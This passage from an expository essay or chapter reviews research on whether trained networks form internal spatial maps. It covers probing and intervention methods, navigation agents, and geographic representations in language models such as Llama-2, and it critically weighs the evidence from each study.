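Researchers look for a map inside a trained network in two main ways. One is to train a simple decoder, called a probe, to predict something they already know, such as the agent's position, from the network's internal activity. The other is to intervene by changing that activity and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the activities of the network's units, the probe's estimate of how far east the agent is might be

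*x̂* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

The researchers fit the probe's weights to one set of examples and test the probe on others. The usual score, *R*², is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

A probe can score well even if the network does not represent how places are arranged. Suppose a robot's network has one unit that is active in the kitchen, one in the hall and one in the bedroom, and that these rooms are 2, 6 and 11 metres east of the front door. A probe with the weights 2, 6 and 11 will estimate the robot's position quite well. But the probe learned those distances from the researchers' examples, and nothing in the network indicates that the hall lies between the other two rooms.

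Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe can score well even on a network with random connections, because the network's activity still depends on its input. Garg proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, a score of 0.6 covers a quarter of the gap, but with a floor of zero and the same ceiling, it covers two-thirds.

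A network may also carry information that it never uses, and no probe score can rule this out. Researchers can rule it out by making the network's state wrong and checking whether the agent makes the corresponding mistake. Mice made such a mistake when experimenters activated their place cells, licking in the wrong place.

### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision, hearing or touch to navigate virtual copies of real houses. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading, all measured from where it had started. Its network was recurrent, so activity from one step fed into the next and could serve as a memory, but no part of it was designed to hold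 a map. The agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there.

In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time, with an efficiency score of 63%, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest path. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way had an efficiency score of only 46%, even with an oracle choosing which way to follow the wall. When the agents' memory was limited to the latest step, they almost never reached the goal, and their performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

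The agents also learned to detect collisions without a touch sensor. A linear probe predicted from the network's activity, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had ended in a collision. This was possible because a blocked step forward doesn't change the agent's position in the usual way, a sensorimotor dependency that the network learned without instruction.

In the most informative experiment, Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which they had trained to start with such memories. The second agent made the same trip with 85% efficiency, 13 points higher than agents that started with an empty memory or with one from an untrained network. It skipped the first agent's detours, sometimes crossed areas the first had never entered, and did equally well in the opposite direction, so the memory was more than a recording of movements to replay.

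In a further test, the second agent received only the copied memory and its own previous action, with no information about its position. It could still often complete trips of up to five metres. The memory therefore passes the tests for an internal representation of the route and the free space around it. This makes it a world model, though the experiments don't show that it is a transition model. The memory is also selective, since the agents tended to forget their detours.

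The agents had a big advantage over a desert ant, because the simulator kept a running total of their movements for them. They only had to learn where the obstacles were, and even this depended on the training. An agent that trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, learned nearly perfect routes there but never reached the goal in a new house.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. The drawn and true plans overlapped by an average of 32.5% of the area covered by either, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network. Some of this accuracy came from the decoder, which had learned what houses are like. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

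The same method gave mixed results for agents with a depth camera. The overlap was 40.1% for the trained network and 42.9% for an untrained one, but the trained network did better on another measure. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that sighted agents may keep a sparser record because they can fill in the details by looking. Brooks, O'Regan and Noë would have expected this. But the failure of one decoder is only weak evidence that a map is missing.

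### A map or a stored route

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) did not give their agent its coordinates. The agent moved through 10-by-10 mazes with about 30% of the squares blocked, and it could see only its own square and the eight around it. Whenever it reached the goal, the program returned it to the start with its memory intact so it could look for a shorter path.

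The training program scored the agent only on the length of its last successful path. In each generation, it tested 100,000 slightly altered copies of a recurrent network on 200 new mazes, then adjusted the network towards the copies that did best. After about 8,000 generations, the agent reached the goal in 96% of unfamiliar mazes, and its final paths were close to the shortest possible.

To look for spatial knowledge, Li and Liu turned each path into a small greyscale image, brightest along the path and fading with distance from it, so that similar paths gave similar images. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the network's 128 units and a weighted sum of the image's 441 pixels that correlate as strongly as possible, and then finds further pairs of sums. Each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.8.

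Random networks gave correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. A tougher control was a network with mostly random activity, constrained just enough to produce particular actions. It matched the path images well on the first few pairs, but the match then fell off rapidly. So part of the match arises because an agent's activity determines where it goes.

The interventions are more persuasive. Li and Liu inserted the activity that went with the best path into the agent's network, and the agent then typically settled on a successful route in about 50 steps instead of 250. The benefit remained when they randomized every dimension except those that correlated with the path images, but disappeared when they randomized only those.

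The plotted results are weaker than the introduction's claim that disturbing the key dimensions doubles path length and halves the success rate. With those dimensions randomized, the agent again needed about 250 steps, no more than in a normal run. This shows that the inserted activity contained useful information and where that information was, but not that an ordinary agent fails without it.

The larger problem is that the images show the agent's own path, not the walls of the maze. The start and goal stayed the same within each maze, so a stored route would be enough to reach the goal. A route that guides the agent and can be wrong is an internal representation, but it contains much less spatial information than a map. Moving the goal after the agent had learned a maze, and seeing whether it took a new short cut, would help distinguish a stored route from a map.

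Li and Liu conclude that sustained sensorimotor interaction is enough for a world model to emerge. They did not train a passive network for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether the agent's own movement was necessary.

### What information about movement adds

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, come closer to that comparison. They trained a network to predict the next image as an agent moved through a simulated world. In one version, a separate module estimated the agent's path from its velocity alone, and training pushed the network's internal state to follow that estimate. They used three worlds: one in which many places looked alike, an indoor scene that kept changing, and a landscape of forest, caves and a river.

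The path estimates improved the map in all three worlds. The error in positions decoded from the network's state fell by 14%, 5% and 16% respectively. The network also kept neighbouring places together better. In the world of look-alike places, its error in predicting the next image fell by 42%. This makes sense, because two identical corridors produce the same image, and the network can distinguish them only by the path that led there.

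Yu and colleagues compared three sources of information about movement:

- the agent's velocity at each moment;
- a conventional path integrator, whose units have continuous activity;
- a path integrator loosely based on part of the hippocampus, whose units fire in spikes and have adjustable thresholds.

All three improved image prediction, and both path integrators preserved neighbourhoods better than velocity alone. Only the brain-inspired integrator reduced the position error in every world. Its advantage was greatest when the module was small. Its error was 90% lower than the conventional integrator's when the module had 128 units and had to reproduce 3,600 simulated place cells.

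The results are good evidence that a record of movement makes a learned map more accurate, but the network without that record still formed a map. A moving agent had also collected the images it learned from, so it lacked only information about the movement. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network had likewise needed the right kind of experience to form an even map. Yu and colleagues' network is the closest of these to having a transition model, but they trained it to predict, so it doesn't show that an agent would acquire such a model just by pursuing goals.

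The same caution applies to *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). One part of its network learned to predict an agent's position and heading from its velocity. Many units in this part developed patterns like those of grid cells, which the designers had not trained it to produce. Without this part, the agents' maps of a maze were fragmented and distorted. When two agents worked together, some units came to respond to the partner's location, and disabling 20 of them impaired the network's predictions of the distance between the agents. These interventions show that the network used its representations of position, but the designers had trained it to predict positions.

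### Places learned from text

Language models are the opposite test case. They have no body, receive words as arbitrary numbers, and learn to predict the next word in a text. If spatial knowledge required movement, they shouldn't have any.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of 39,585 places into the Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probe for the largest model reached an *R*² of 0.91, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

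Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the model might contain only a separate signal for each country, with the probe supplying the countries' positions, like the robot with a unit for each room. To check, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself had learned some geography.

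Their interventions on spatial units were limited. Switching off a single location-sensitive unit made the smallest model worse at predicting some geographical words, such as "Europe" after a description of the continent's highest mountain, but they listed only the contexts where the damage was greatest. A date-sensitive unit gave a clearer result, since fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song or book.

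Later work suggests the map is coarse. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that often appear near it. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which separate places with similar names, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model scored about 0.9 on the same places, with a typical error of 758 kilometres, against 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors.

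Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country every time would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the probes did worse there than always guessing the continent's average position. That is hard to reconcile with a single coordinate grid covering the world.

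The model does have finer information about location than these figures suggest, but an ordinary probe recovers little of it. Barenholtz removed from the model's activity everything a linear probe could use to identify the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the new probe's estimates had correlations of 0.55 with true latitude and 0.53 with true longitude.

### How text comes to contain a map

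Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the geography comes from. Their theory assumes that how often two place names appear near each other depends on how common each name is and on the distance *d* between the places:

*P*(A, B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B) × *C*(*d*).

Suppose Kansas and Nebraska each appear in one passage in a thousand. By chance, they would appear together in one passage in a million. If neighbouring states appear together 20 times as often as chance predicts, and distant ones only twice as often, the text contains information about distance. With enough pairs, these ratios determine the layout of the states, much as multidimensional scaling recovered the tray agent's positions from a table of distances.

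Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced items, word vectors based on such statistics vary in regular waves across the layout, and that a linear probe can recover the coordinates from them. The American states aren't evenly spaced, so they calculated the expected patterns for the 48 contiguous states numerically, and these agreed well with the patterns in word vectors and in a language model. Turning or reflecting a map leaves every distance unchanged, so statistics of this kind can't show which way is north, and the probe has to learn that from the latitudes and longitudes it is trained on.

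The same mathematics applies to time. Months form a circle in the models' activity, and years form a curved line. The circle remains even when the statistics on how often months appear together are removed, because words such as "ski" are also associated with certain times of year.

It is less clear how usable such maps are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes reconstructed a grid world from a language model's activity while the model was solving a navigation task. But the model's prompt contained the whole grid, so the probes may have recovered what the model had just read. In *Thinking on Maps* (2025), agents based on large models explored symbolic maps a little at a time. Once they had seen enough of a map, how they explored it had little effect on how well they reasoned about it. The form in which they stored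 their experience mattered much more, and a larger or newer model was not enough by itself to improve their spatial abilities.

On this evidence, a language model has a partial, static world model of geography. Gurnee and Tegmark call it an ingredient of a fuller model, not a model of how the world changes. These studies don't show that it works as a transition model for travel.

It still counts against the claim that an agent must move to learn how places are related, but not against the view that such knowledge originally comes from movement, because the people who wrote the text could move. They travelled between neighbouring towns, surveyed coastlines and traded across borders, and their writing preserves traces of the distances. Poincaré's immovable being could learn only from its own sensations, not from other people's reports.

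Knowing geography is also different from perceiving where something is. Coordinates for Paris and Lyon don't give a language model the dispositions to turn or reach that Evans's account requires. A robot controlled by the model could use the coordinates to plan a journey south, but it would still have to learn which motor commands turn it south.
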